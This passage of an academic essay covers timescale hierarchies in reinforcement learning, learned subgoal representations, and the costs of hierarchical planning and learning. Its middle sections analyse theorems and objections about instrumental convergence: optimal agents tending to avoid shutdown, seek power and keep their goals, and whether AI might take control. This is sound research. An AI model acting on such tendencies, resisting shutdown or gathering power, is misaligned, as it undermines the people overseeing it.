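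In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) studied agents whose subgoals were coloured locations they had to visit in a set order. The agents either moved on a grid or controlled a simulated four-legged robot. The researchers recorded the agents and trained networks to predict each agent's next action from what it had seen and done so far. The recordings contained no rewards or subgoal labels.

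In the grid version, a linear probe could identify the location an agent was heading for, and became more confident as the agent moved. The probe worked well from the middle layers of the network to the last. To test for use, Kobayashi and colleagues trained a small edit for each subgoal. If *e* is the list of numbers that represents the activity at some layer, and U is a matrix for the chosen subgoal, the edit replaces *e* with

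*e* + U*e*

Applying these edits in a new order made the network act as an agent and visit the locations in that order, even in sequences longer than any in its training. The edits worked best near the middle of the network. In the last layers the subgoal was still easy to decode, but editing it had less effect, so decoding a subgoal from a layer does not establish that the network uses it there.

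The researchers had used the correct labels to train these edits, so the edits themselves might have supplied the subgoals. In the next experiment, a second network, the metacontroller, was trained without labels to predict the agents' actions by choosing edits and when to switch between them. Its switches coincided almost perfectly with the agents' changes of destination. When the original network could change along with the metacontroller, the metacontroller usually switched only once, at the start. The divisions between subgoals therefore seem to have been present in the original network already.

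This is the best evidence so far that a network can contain and use subgoals that nobody labelled for it. It is less informative about where subgoals come from, because the researchers built them into the tasks and the recorded agents were already pursuing them. The network learned to represent these subgoals because they help predict what the agents do next, much as assuming that the traveller is trying to reach the pass helps an observer predict the traveller's next move.

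The robot's legs move at every step while its destination stays the same for many steps, so there is a gap between speeds here too. But the slow variable, the destination, is the purpose of the agent in the recording. Using its slowness to explain that purpose would be circular, as it was in the case of the woman who stays in one room to finish her book.

### What a capable agent has to contain

Experiments cover only the agents that someone has tested, but *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025), an earlier version of *General agents contain world models*, proves a result about any agent that is good enough at enough tasks. The paper defines an agent as a rule that takes in a goal and everything that has happened so far, and returns an action. A goal can be a sequence of up to *n* subgoals. An agent with failure rate δ achieves every such goal with at least 1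 − δ times the best possible probability.

To recover the agent's model of the world, we give it goals that it can meet in either of two incompatible ways, such as crossing on many or on few of a fixed number of tries at the pass. Its choice shows which it is more likely to manage. After enough of these choices, we can estimate the probability P of any transition, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

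Suppose that a traveller achieves every goal at least half as often as the best possible agent, and that the chance of crossing at the pass is 0.01. The theorem guarantees an error of at most 0.01, which is as large as the probability itself, only if she can handle goals with about 400 subgoals. Reducing the error to 0.001 would require about 40,000. The error shrinks faster for nearly perfect agents, but Richens and colleagues note that an imperfect agent may not have to learn rare transitions at all. The theorem's guarantee is therefore weakest for rare transitions, which Kosoy's account needs most because the slow level depends on them.

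*World Models in Pieces* (2026) makes the guarantee more local, since real agents are good at some things and bad at others. If a traveller is reliable at goals that depend on crossing at the pass, we can recover the probability of crossing there even if she is hopeless at other goals.

Neither result shows that an agent represents its subgoals. The calculation takes the goal and the behaviour as inputs and uses them to find the model. If we tell the traveller to reach the pass and then the field of B, the pass is in our instructions, but if we mention only the field of B, the theorem doesn't require anything inside her to stand for the pass. Richens and colleagues also say they prove that the model exists, not that the agent plans with it. The theorem would apply even to an enormous table that listed an action for every goal and every history.

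An observer who had the model and a final goal could calculate the slow values, and from them the subgoals. An agent could do the same whenever it needed a subgoal, then discard it. A search for permanent goal representations would miss such an agent, even though it plans exactly as the planner view describes.

### Goals in the way an agent divides the world

Perhaps we should not expect an agent to represent a goal separately. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz imagines Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. Masha no longer thinks or feels that keeping meat and dairy apart matters. But when she plans lunch, she still asks herself whether to have meat or dairy. If she asked herself whether to have something spicy instead, she might eat something else.

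Aronowitz argues that Masha still values parts of her old life, and that these values remain in how she divides up her options. To make a decision manageable, a person has to group countless possible situations and actions into a few. The grouping determines which problem the person solves, so two people with the same explicit values can reasonably act differently. Aronowitz accepts that an agent could in principle work out the best grouping from its explicit values and expectations. But she thinks human groupings have several other sources, including the layout of places and the presence of particular people, so they don't merely reflect explicit values. She doesn't apply the argument to ideal agents.

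The valleys show how much a grouping can matter. A traveller who distinguishes "field" from "pass" but not one valley from the other can't plan to leave A and stay in B. The best she can do is work everywhere, for an average wage of about 1.8 instead of 2.44. A traveller who distinguishes the valleys can at least ask how to get from A to B. Someone looking for a stored goal in her mind might find only the distinction between the valleys, but that distinction makes the subgoal possible.

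It is less clear that a division is a value. A menu that separates fish from meat can affect what people order even if they don't care about the difference. Masha's case is more convincing because her division comes from something she once cared about. The branches of Kosoy's tree come from the speed of movement, not from anything the traveller wants, so the tree doesn't reintroduce Byrnes's flags in another form.

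Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, start with the goal and derive the division from it. They define a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over experiences, which are sequences of actions and observations. Distributions ranked equally form a single "telic state". Someone who only wants to reach the park can treat all routes there as the same. If she also wants coffee on the way, the routes that pass a café become a separate group.

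This approach and Kosoy's tree can divide the same environment differently. If the fields in both valleys paid 1, a traveller who cared only about wages would have no reason to distinguish a life of work in A from one in B, so the two lives would belong to the same telic state. The tree would still have two branches, because crossings would be as rare as before. We could therefore change what people want in a familiar place, keep the movements the same, and see whether people divide the place differently.

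Existing evidence suggests that both the structure of the environment and the agent's goals affect how the agent divides up its environment. Li and McClelland cite 2020 work by Tomov and colleagues, which found that people group locations by the links between them but also by how similar their rewards are. Amir and colleagues don't derive everything from goals, since they assume that the agent already has a fixed model of its environment. If goals shape part of the division, a traveller who wants wages and one who wants flowers may describe the same country differently. Both may still go to the pass, but they don't have to represent it in the same way, or at all.

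## The view that convergence comes from the futures a state keeps open

Agents with different goals might go to the same state because it leaves more futures open than the alternatives. Turner and colleagues turned this idea into theorems about Markov decision processes. The theorems compare the best policies for different reward functions, so they don't depend on how an agent finds its policy or whether it represents any goals. They also don't require one part of the world to change faster than another.

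### Power as average attainable value

Turner and colleagues take an MDP without rewards and then draw the rewards at random. Each draw has a best policy, which gives every state *s* a value v\*(*s*). The power of a state is the average of this value over all the draws, with two adjustments:

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[ v\*(*s*) − r(*s*) ]

Subtracting r(*s*) removes the reward for the state the agent is already in, which it can't influence. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

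In their main example, an agent starts at a junction, where it can shut down for good or enter a room on the left or right. It can't come back from either room. Each room has an entrance and two inner spots, and the agent can move freely between the spots. It can stay indefinitely at either spot in the right-hand room, but at only one in the left-hand room, where it has to leave the other after one step.

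Suppose the reward for each state is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. After shutdown the agent has no choices left, so its power is the average reward of a single state, 1/2. At a spot in the right-hand room, it can choose the better of two spots. The larger of two such numbers averages 2/3, so its power is 2/3. At the spot in the left-hand room where it can stay, its power is

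(2/3 + γ/2) / (1 + γ)

This falls from 2/3 to 7/12 as γ rises from 0 to 1, because an agent that prefers the other spot can be there only every second step.

For an agent that maximises average reward, going right at the junction is best under 47 per cent of reward functions, going left under 29 per cent and shutting down under 24 per cent.

### The symmetry argument

These percentages depend on the uniform distribution, so Turner and colleagues use a symmetry argument that doesn't rely on it. Suppose a reward function makes left better than right, and we swap the rewards of the matching states in the two rooms. The agent can now do on the right, under the new rewards, everything it could do on the left under the old ones, so right is now better. Each reward function that favours left therefore has its own partner that favours right. The reverse doesn't hold, because the agent can stay in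 a state in the right-hand room but would have to leave the matching state on the left.

So whichever eight rewards we choose, at least as many ways of assigning them to the eight states favour right as favour left. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote that right always wins or ties.

They prove a similar result about where an agent that maximises average reward ends up. Shutdown is usually a single state that the agent can never leave, whereas an agent that stays on can settle in many other states, so most arrangements of the rewards favour staying on. In Pac-Man, for example, a player caught by a ghost is stuck on the final screen, while one who escapes can still reach thousands of other long-run patterns. Most reward functions therefore favour escape, even though most have nothing to do with the game's score.

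Turner and colleagues give an example in which going to the state with the most power is a detour for most reward functions. Their proofs cover only optimal policies in finite MDPs, though *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the theory to learned policies.

One of their smaller results connects power with timescales. If an agent can always move between two states in one step, in either direction, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the states differ in power by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 when γ is 0.99. For a patient agent, large differences in power therefore require moves that are slow or impossible to undo.

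In the two valleys the traveller can always come back, and if she cares only about her average reward, all four places have the same power. Power therefore gives her no reason to prefer the pass to the field, although the pass is an instrumental goal for her under many rewards. So a place can be worth seeking for many goals without keeping more futures open. This doesn't contradict the theorems, which only give conditions under which a tendency exists.

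### Objections to counting goals

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that an agent acts on its own rewards, not on rearrangements of them. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, most rearrangements of these numbers give a crime the highest value, but he is no more likely to commit one. He also argues that a capable agent with reasonable training could not easily have ended up with the rearranged values.

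This is a good objection to using the theorems as a forecast. Turner and colleagues partly accept it, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function but that this may be hard. The objection matters less if we only want to know why agents with different goals would share subgoals, because then we have to consider a range of goals, and counting is a reasonable way to do so.

Thorstad also argues that the theorems don't support fears of an AI taking control from humanity. Turner and colleagues use "power" to mean the ability to achieve one's goals, and an agent could seek that to save the whales. In an earlier version, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he complained that such models describe agents clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to understand why they shouldn't.

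His most damaging example against the counting argument is Dreamland. It replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep, which the agent can move around freely but never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. In the two-room example, replacing shutdown with ten such states raises the share of reward functions that favour this option from 24 to 76 per cent.

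Someone could reply that a sensible agent would see that the dreams are similar and value them about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but points out that it abandons the original argument, which assumed that each state's reward could differ from the others'.

The same problem arises without any physical change if each state includes a complete log of the agent's choices, even choices made after shutdown that have no other effect. No two histories then lead to the same state. If the agent always has the same number of actions, the graph becomes a tree that branches equally everywhere, and if we draw a separate reward for each state, every state has the same power. The obvious reply is that few agents care about such a log. If rewards depend only on the rest of the world, the original tendencies return. So besides the graph, the theorems need an assumption about which differences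 matter to agents.

### Weaker biases and incomplete rankings

Gallow also draws an agent's desires at random, but includes desires about the choice itself as well as its results. An agent that wants to calculate digits of π, for example, might dislike taking time off to gather resources. In a one-off choice between two acts, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either. With four acts, it has at least a 12.5 per cent chance of choosing each one.

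Gallow still finds three biases, one of which is towards acts that leave less to chance. If an act could lead to several worlds with probabilities Pᵢ, and desires are normally distributed, our uncertainty about how much a random agent would like the act is proportional to √(ΣPᵢ²). The square root is 1 for a certain outcome and 1/2 for four equally likely ones. An act whose appeal varies more is more likely to rank first, but also more likely to rank last.

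There is also a bias towards acts that allow more choices later. Suppose an agent is offered ten prizes, one a day, and the game ends when it takes one. The first prize is its favourite one time in ten, so it waits nine times in ten. But this isn't a bias towards survival. Suppose instead that an agent can either leave safely or play Russian roulette, and that it faces the same choice again if it plays and lives. The bias can favour roulette, because playing may lead to more choices.

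The remaining bias is towards keeping one's desires. Suppose an agent can choose between *a* and *b* later, or change its desires now so that it will certainly choose *a*. If it keeps its desires, it gets the better of two outcomes, and if it changes them, it gets a third outcome. With independent random desires, it will prefer to keep them two times in three.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a stronger connection between power and convergence. He measures an agent's power by the set of lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes) it can bring about. If one position offers every lottery that another does and some more, a random agent is more likely to choose it. If that position extends the range of lotteries in every direction, almost every agent will choose it and will even run a small risk to get there. A dead agent has only one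 lottery, and a living one could usually get the same lottery by doing nothing, so survival normally counts as power. This is compatible with Gallow's roulette example, because roulette doesn't offer the certain survival that leaving does.

Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will choose. Suppose there are four outcomes. In the first position, an agent can rule out any one outcome and get the others with equal probability. In the second, it can give any one outcome a probability of 1/2 and the others 1/6 each. An agent that likes every outcome except one prefers the first position, because its chance of getting an outcome it likes is 1 there and 5/6 in the second. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, where its chance is 1/2 instead of 1/3. Which position more agents choose therefore depends on how many of them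 like most of the outcomes. The prediction that an agent will seek power is firmer if it could gain near-absolute power, because almost any goal would benefit from that.

### Whether a rational agent keeps its goals

Goal preservation survived Gallow's analysis better than most items on Bostrom's list, but *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require it. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days, and she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. She doesn't press it. She paints on the first day, then stops on the second because she no longer has the goal. According to the paper, she is never instrumentally irrational, because she never fails at a goal she still has.

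Critics replied that she is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because at that point she still wants a blue wall and knows she will get one only if she keeps the goal. The paper's answer is that means-end rationality doesn't forbid setting oneself up to fail at a goal one will no longer have.

The disagreement is about what it is to have a goal. If R₀ is the agent's reward function today and Rₜ is the one it will have at step *t*, it could rank its plans by either of these sums:

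Σ R₀(*s*ₜ) or Σ Rₜ(*s*ₜ)

An agent that uses R₀ throughout has a reason to press the button. One that uses Rₜ does not, and might even prefer to adopt a goal that is easy to satisfy. An MDP with a fixed reward function assumes that the agent uses R₀ throughout. The paper shows that we need this assumption, but it doesn't predict that AI systems will abandon their goals.

Marian's button matters only because painting takes longer than a day. If she could finish the wall at once, losing the goal afterwards would not harm the wall. Other supposedly convergent goals also concern things that have to last, which suggests that timescales may explain the convergence.

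### Why lasting things are useful

Money, tools, knowledge and a working body usually outlast the tasks they help with. Suppose a tool saves one unit of reward on a share *q* of an agent's tasks, one task per step, and has a chance δ of breaking at each step. To an agent that doesn't discount, the tool is worth about

*q*/δ

If it helps with one task in ten and lasts a thousand steps on average, it is worth about 100. This is a difference in slow value, like the 260 between the two valleys. Resources also persist in an early model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, which Thorstad describes. An agent divides resources among the regions of a universe, and whatever it doesn't spend carries over to later steps. It is willing to drain a region it is indifferent to, and prefers to do so if that lets it gain more elsewhere.

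But persistence alone doesn't make something useful, since scars and pebbles last for years. Persistence isn't necessary either, because people with all sorts of goals want electricity, which they usually consume the moment it is generated. The argument most directly explains why one agent with many tasks wants a tool. To explain why agents with different final goals want the same tool, we have to add that their tasks overlap.

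The timescale account has another argument that doesn't depend on particular tools. Suppose the traveller cares only about which valley she is in, not what she does there. Her behaviour inside valley A then matters only because it affects her exit rate. Even if the valley had thirty places and a billion policies, she would want either the highest exit rate or the lowest, so every such goal calls for one of the same two means, getting out or staying put.

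John Wentworth reached a similar conclusion without relying on speed. He argued that noise between distant parts of the world wipes out most details about an object *X*, so anything far from *X* depends only on a summary f(*X*). For example, a distant part of a computer depends on whether a transistor is on or off, but not on its exact voltage. An agent with no special interest in things near *X* will therefore care only about controlling f(*X*), and agents with different goals will compete over the same summaries. In a long strategy game, the exact positions of a player's units soon stop mattering, while her resources continue to matter.

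Time can have the same effect as distance. Where the traveller starts within a valley stops mattering long before which valley she starts in, so the valley's name is a good summary of her starting point for any goal about the more distant future.

Both arguments narrow down what agents will try to control, but neither implies that those agents will all push it in the same direction. For example, if the traveller's rewards for being in A and in B are independent draws from the same distribution, she will want to leave A for only half of her possible goals.

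### How many travellers want the pass

The share is smaller still if waiting costs her wages. Suppose the fields in A and B pay *a* and *b*, drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, and the passes pay nothing. Tarsney leaves calculations with uniform draws to future research, but this case is simple. By the threshold we found earlier, a traveller in A heads for the pass if *b* is more than 11/9 of *a*, in the limit of rare crossings. This happens with probability

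Pr( *a* < 9*b*/11 ) = 9/22, or about 41 per cent

By symmetry, she heads for the pass in B under another 41 per cent of goals. So under 9/11 of goals, or 82 per cent, she heads for the pass in one valley or the other. Under the remaining 18 per cent, the wages are too similar to justify the wait, and she works wherever she is.

This is a serious problem for timescale separation as an explanation of convergence. The hierarchy correctly identifies the pass as the possible subgoal, but if we met a traveller in A and knew nothing about her wages, we should bet that she will stay at work. Making the crossings rarer wouldn't help, because when she doesn't discount, the threshold doesn't depend on ε.

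The share does grow if the pass leads to more valleys. Suppose there are *n* other valleys with the same rules of movement and with field wages drawn independently from a uniform distribution. The total chance of crossing at any pass is still 0.01 per step, and when the traveller crosses, she chooses which valley to enter.

Her best plan follows a simple rule. She should head for the pass wherever the field pays less than *g*, her long-run average reward under that plan. When she is indifferent between field and pass, a step at either is worth the same amount, and by the optimality equation that amount has to be *g*. If the best field pays *m* and the next best pays *s*, then

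*g* = 0.81*m* + 0.01*s* if *s* < 9*m*/11, and otherwise *g* = 0.45(*m* + *s*)

In the first case she works only in the best valley. In the second she works in at least the two best, because the second is too good to be worth leaving. Averaging over the random wages gives these shares:

| Other valleys | Share of goals under which she leaves work for the pass in A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 41% |
| 2 | 55% |
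| 3 | 62% |
| 5 | 70% |
| 9 | 77% |
| 49 | 87% |

With two other valleys, heading for the pass is already the better bet. The share approaches 90 per cent but never exceeds it, because even in the best valley she spends a tenth of her time at the pass. Her long-run average is therefore at most 0.9 of the best wage, so she has no reason to leave a field that pays more.

Being able to choose which valley she goes to matters as much as the number of valleys. If each crossing took her to one of the others at random, the share would approach only about 62 per cent as the number of valleys grew. She would often pass through several poor valleys before finding a good one, so more fields would be worth staying in.

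These results suggest a way to combine the two accounts. The slow level identifies the pass and how much she loses by waiting there, and the number of valleys she can reach from it determines how many goals make the wait worthwhile. We would then count metastates instead of individual states. This might also seem to solve the Dreamland problem, since an agent moving quickly between a thousand dreams would stay in one metastate.

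But it doesn't solve the problem for every kind of goal. In the two valleys example, if we divide the field in B into ten patches with independent wages and let the traveller choose freely among them, she will choose the best one. The share of goals that send her from A to the pass therefore rises from 41 to 74 per cent, although B is still a single metastate.

If she instead cares only about which valley she is in, dividing its field changes nothing. She also loses nothing by waiting at the pass, so she will leave A unless it is her favourite. With *n* other valleys, she leaves in *n*/(*n* + 1) of cases, or 90 per cent when there are nine. Counting metastates is therefore safe for goals that depend only on slow variables, but we can't infer from the speed of the valleys how many agents have such goals.

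## Whether the hierarchy makes learning and control cheaper

Kosoy claimed that planning in her hierarchies takes time polynomial in the length of their description, and she hoped that agents could also learn the hierarchies efficiently. The evidence is much better for planning, where the agent already has the tree and all the probabilities, than for learning, where it has to discover them.

### What planning costs without a hierarchy

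Value iteration, the planning method from the four-rooms example, improves rough values for the states in passes. In each pass, for every action in every state, it adds up the values of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. With |S| states and |A| actions, a pass takes up to |S|²|A| operations. That is 32 for the traveller's four places and two actions, but about two trillion for a tree with twenty levels of two-way forks. Even if each state leads to only a few others, the planner still has to visit all 1,048,576 leaves.

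Rare crossings also increase the number of passes needed. Under the traveller's best plan, the slow eigenvalue is about 0.99, so an error in the estimated difference between the valleys takes about 69 passes to halve. If crossings were ten times rarer, it would take about 690. A planner can avoid these passes by solving the equations for all states together, but the work then usually grows with the cube of the number of states.

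The two-level calculation avoids both kinds of extra work. It needs only a few passes inside each valley and a small calculation for the difference in slow value, and the amount of work doesn't depend on how rare the crossings are. Timescale separation therefore reduces the number of passes, but not the number of states.

### Counting the forks of a tree

A tree with *d* levels of forks and *k* branches at each fork has *k*ᵈ leaves. The number of forks is

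1 + *k* + *k*² + … + *k*ᵈ⁻¹ = (*k*ᵈ − 1)/(*k* − 1)

A tree with two-way forks has only one fewer fork than it has leaves. A planner that solves a separate small problem at every fork must therefore solve 1,048,575 problems in the tree with twenty levels. Each problem is easy, but the total still grows with the number of states.

The hierarchy simplifies learning and control in the way Kosoy wants only if parts of it repeat. Suppose each level has at most three types of fork, where two forks are of the same type if everything below them is alike, including the rewards. The planner then has at most 60 different problems to solve across the twenty levels. A twenty-first level would double the number of leaves but add at most three problems. The description grows equally slowly, because for each type it only has to list the types of the branches and the rules for moving between them.

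If every leaf had its own wage, no two forks would be alike, and the description would contain over a million wages. Planning might still take time polynomial in the length of the description, but the description would be as long as the list of states.

Even identical valleys can call for different behaviour. If one copy of valley A has a rich neighbour and another has a poor one, the traveller should head for the pass in the first copy and work in the second. The planner therefore has to find the best behaviour in valley A for each transition bonus that might apply, not just solve the valley once.

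### Repeated parts with few exits

Wen, Precup and colleagues (2020) analyse this kind of reuse in *On Efficiency in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. They divide the states of an MDP into parts and call two parts equivalent if they have the same internal transitions and rewards. Their example is a robot that collects rubbish in a building where many floors have the same layout.

A part's exit states are the states outside it that the agent can enter directly from inside. An exit profile assigns a value to each of these exit states, and so summarises everything outside the part. The planner chooses several profiles for each kind of part and finds the best behaviour for each profile. It then chooses among these behaviours to solve a smaller problem whose only states are the start and the exit states.

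If the largest part has M states including its exits, there are K kinds of part, E exit states in total and at most X profiles per kind, the planning cost is of order

X · (KM²|A| + E²) · M

compared with |S|²|A|M for ordinary value iteration. Suppose a country has 1,000 valleys of three kinds. Each has thirty places, one place of arrival and exits to two neighbours. With two actions and a hundred profiles per kind, the formula gives about 3.2 billion operations, instead of 58 billion. Almost all of the remaining work is at the upper level, which has 1,000 exit states. More levels might reduce it, but the analysis covers only two.

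The guarantee on quality is less encouraging, since it only limits the lost reward to E times the worst loss from using the nearest profile instead of the right one. A hundred profiles allow ten values for each of two exits, which is too coarse for the bound to guarantee anything when there are 1,000 exit states. A finer grid soon takes more computation than ordinary planning, and the number of profiles grows exponentially with the number of exits from a part.

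Timescale separation could help here. If a valley has fifty exit states that all lie in valley B, an exit profile needs only B's slow value instead of fifty separate values. In valley A, the best behaviour for any possible bonus is either working or heading for the pass, so the planner needs only those two behaviours.

Other assumptions fit the valleys less well. Wen and colleagues study episodes that always end, and count the total reward without discounting. They prove that planning loses nothing if each fixed policy is certain to leave a part at one particular exit state, which is always true of a part with a single exit, such as Valley A. But in their model an exit is worth the same whenever the agent reaches it, while the traveller in Valley A goes to the pass in order to leave sooner.

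Their cost formula also assumes that an agent following the best plan never revisits a state, whereas the traveller does so repeatedly. They say they could relax this assumption. Their analysis does not require a gap between speeds.

### Dividing a problem without repetition

Dividing a large problem into parts can save computation even if no two parts are alike. Bouvrie and Maggioni estimate how much computation their method of clusters and bottlenecks needs under favourable conditions. If *n* states form clusters of size *C*, and solving each cluster takes about *C*³ operations, solving them all takes about *nC*². For a million states in clusters of ten, that is about 100 million operations, compared with about 10¹⁸ for solving the whole problem at once.

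Repeating the division at higher levels makes the computation for each round of improvement of order *n* log *n*. This estimate relies on clusters being about equal in size, there being roughly as many bottlenecks as clusters, and the process converging in relatively few rounds. The last assumption is plausible if movement within each cluster mixes quickly, as it does in a timescale hierarchy.

Bouvrie and Maggioni also prove that their algorithm reaches an optimal policy from any starting point, because it alternates between improving the clusters and updating the bottlenecks. A poor first solution at the upper level therefore slows the algorithm but doesn't reduce the final reward. Dividing the problem into clusters reduces the computation from *n*³ to *n* log *n*, where *n* is the number of states. That is still slightly more than *n*, while Kosoy's claim requires far less than *n*.

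These estimates take the division as given. *Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time* (Jinnai, Abel and colleagues, 2018) studies how hard it is to choose the best shortcuts, or options, each of which leads from a single starting state to a single end state. The task is to find the smallest set that lets value iteration finish within a given number of passes.

Finding the smallest set of options that makes every state's value accurate in time is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. The proof uses the set-cover problem, an example of which is choosing the fewest fire stations that leave no house too far from one. In the planning problem, a state is covered if an option begins close enough to it for the state's value to become accurate in time. The problem remains hard when moves are certain to succeed, but an algorithm can then guarantee a set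 at most about log *n* times the size of the smallest. When the outcomes of moves are random, no efficient algorithm can do much better in the worst case than returning every candidate option, under a standard assumption about computation.

Jinnai and colleagues' approximation algorithms take more computation than solving the MDP, so they are useful mainly for judging other methods. In a small grid of four rooms, the best options started close to the doorways, and options based on betweenness did almost as well.

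The result rules out a general method for efficiently finding the best hierarchy, but Kosoy needs only the groups of states separated by slow crossings. An eigenvector calculation can find these in polynomial time when the gap is clear. However, that calculation takes the full list of states as input, so it can't keep the total computation below the number of states.

### Freezing the slow state

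Wang and Jiang (2026), in *Frozen-State Value Iteration*, describe an algorithm that directly uses the distinction between fast and slow variables. In a shop, for example, stock might change quickly and demand slowly. The state is a pair (*x*, *y*), where *x* is slow and *y* is fast. In one step, *x* can move at most a fraction α of the largest distance *y* can move.

The algorithm first freezes *x* and plans as if it would stay the same for the next few steps. For each value of *x*, it works backwards from step T, where it sets J to zero:

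J(*x*, *y*, *t*) = max over *a* of [ *r*(*x*, *y*, *a*) + γ E J(*x*, *y′*, *t* + 1) ]

This is easier than ordinary planning because only the fast state can change. The values of *x* don't affect one another, so separate processors can handle them in parallel.

Next, the algorithm works out where this short plan would lead over T steps if *x* moved normally. It then plans at the upper level, where each decision covers T steps:

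V(*x*₀, *y*₀) = max over *a* of E[ *r*(*x*₀, *y*₀, *a*) + γ J(*x*₁, *y*₁, 1) + γᵀ V(*x*_T, *y*_T) ]

The resulting policy takes one action from the upper level and T − 1 actions from the short plan, then repeats the cycle. The calculation treats the slow state as fixed, but the actual state keeps changing while the policy runs.

The hierarchy reduces computation mainly through γᵀ. With a discount factor of 0.995, ordinary value iteration needs about 920 passes to guarantee that an error shrinks to a hundredth of its original size. If T is 6, each upper-level pass multiplies the error by at most 0.970, so about 150 passes are enough. But the algorithm doesn't reduce the number of states, so each pass still takes up to |S|²|A| operations.

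Wang and Jiang prove that the regret is at most the sum of three errors. The first is an error in estimating the reward over T steps, because the short plan holds the slow state fixed and leaves out everything after step T. The second comes from carrying the effects of freezing the slow state into the upper level's long future. The third comes from stopping the upper-level calculation early, and it is the only one that disappears with more passes. In a numerical example, the bound favours T = 16 for a small computing budget, T = 9 for a medium one and ordinary value iteration for a large one.

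The bound stays above zero even if α is zero, because the short plan still ignores what comes after step T. The limit control principle is stronger here, since under it the loss vanishes as the crossings become rarer.

In the valleys example, freezing the valley goes wrong because the traveller then sees no benefit in being at the pass. If T is 6 and she discounts very little, she heads for the pass on one step in six and works on the other five. Her long-run average reward is about 2.12, compared with 1.8 for always working and 2.44 for the best plan. Making the crossings rarer wouldn't improve this. Adding the transition bonus of 2.6 to the frozen problem's reward for the pass would restore the best plan.

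The algorithm is better suited to slow variables that move in small steps, such as demand. The traveller's valley changes rarely, but completely.

Wang and Jiang tested the method on three problems with a discount factor of 0.995, using a simulator to estimate what would happen next. They measured computation by counting how often each algorithm looked up a value.

The inventory problem had 561 states and 11 possible orders, and demand changed in about one period out of five. Freezing demand for T = 6 or T = 12 periods gave nearly optimal results with much less computation than ordinary value iteration. Results improved faster at first with T = 12, but the longer freeze later caused larger errors, and T = 6 was the best compromise.

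The grid problem had 4,356 states and 32 actions. An agent accepted a task, picked up an object and delivered it elsewhere. With T = 3 the agent never did well, because the short plan was too short for useful navigation. With T = 6 it quickly reached 75 per cent of the optimal result. Ordinary value iteration needed nearly three times as much computation to reach the same level.

In the pricing problem, a seller chose among 21 prices, and customers compared each price with what they had come to expect. Their memory for past prices and their sensitivity to changes shifted slowly. The problem had 15,150 states, so Wang and Jiang approximated the values, first with a linear formula and then with a small neural network. Freezing helped both, but it helped the network more, whose training was less stable without freezing. Setting T = 3 again gave poor results.

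On the first two problems, but not on pricing, they also tested a planner that ignored the slow state and filled in a random value whenever the simulator needed one. In the inventory problem, this planner ordered stock without regard to current demand and performed badly.

### Learning when the hierarchy is known

*Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a standard bound on how much experience a learner needs without a hierarchy. To come within η of the best return for one goal, assuming that each action has at most two possible outcomes, it needs a number of samples in proportion to

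|S||A| / ((1 − γ)³η²)

Slow levels make this bound much worse. If crossings become ten times rarer, a learner that still gives them weight needs 1 − γ to be about ten times smaller, which makes the bound a thousand times larger.

Robert, Pike-Burke and Faisal (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Goal-Conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, prove a lower bound on the number of samples a hierarchical learner needs when its high level sets goals for its low level. The bound limits how many samples a given division into levels can save. In a workshop version, they tested a simple learner on tasks whose difficulty they varied over several orders of magnitude. *Q-Shaped Options for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses their work to estimate how many samples learning with options takes, and notes that when each option lasts only one step, the number is about the same as without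 a hierarchy.

Wen and colleagues give a guarantee for learning, in the form of a regret bound. For their type of learner, the bound is proportional to |S| without a hierarchy and to M√K with one. In the country of 1,000 valleys, the hierarchy reduces this factor from 30,000 to about 55. In our two valleys, it makes the bound slightly worse. Each valley has two places and one exit state, so M is 3, and their different wages make them different kinds, so K is 2. M√K is then about 4.2, while |S| is 4.

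The most recent result, in *Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Best Policy Identification* (Jonsson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2026), is an algorithm that learns both levels at the same time. This is difficult because the upper level's choices keep changing as the lower level improves. The number of episodes the algorithm needs does not depend on the number of groups at the upper level. When the total reward in each episode is at most one, the bound on the number of episodes is smaller than for the same method without a hierarchy by a factor equal to the number of groups.

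The general bound is less favourable. It is smaller than the bound for learning without a hierarchy only if the number of groups exceeds the square of the number of upper-level decisions in an episode. With 100 such decisions per episode, there would have to be more than 10,000 groups.

Jonsson and colleagues also require that any lower-level policy nearly as good as the best one for its own task lead to nearly the same places. A timescale hierarchy can violate this condition. If two places in valley A paid the same wage but only one was near the pass, two ways of living could score equally well on the lower level's task while giving very different chances of crossing. Adding the transition bonus to the lower level's reward would distinguish them, but the learner would need the slow values to calculate the bonus.

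These guarantees depend on what the learner already knows. Wen and colleagues assume it knows the division and which parts are alike. Jonsson and colleagues assume it knows the division and the rewards, and has to learn only the movements. Drappo, Robert and colleagues, in *Efficient Exploitation of Hierarchical Structure in Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning*, also assume a known division. In the first two analyses, the learner returns to the start after each episode, so no mistake lasts longer than an episode.

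### Finding the hierarchy from experience

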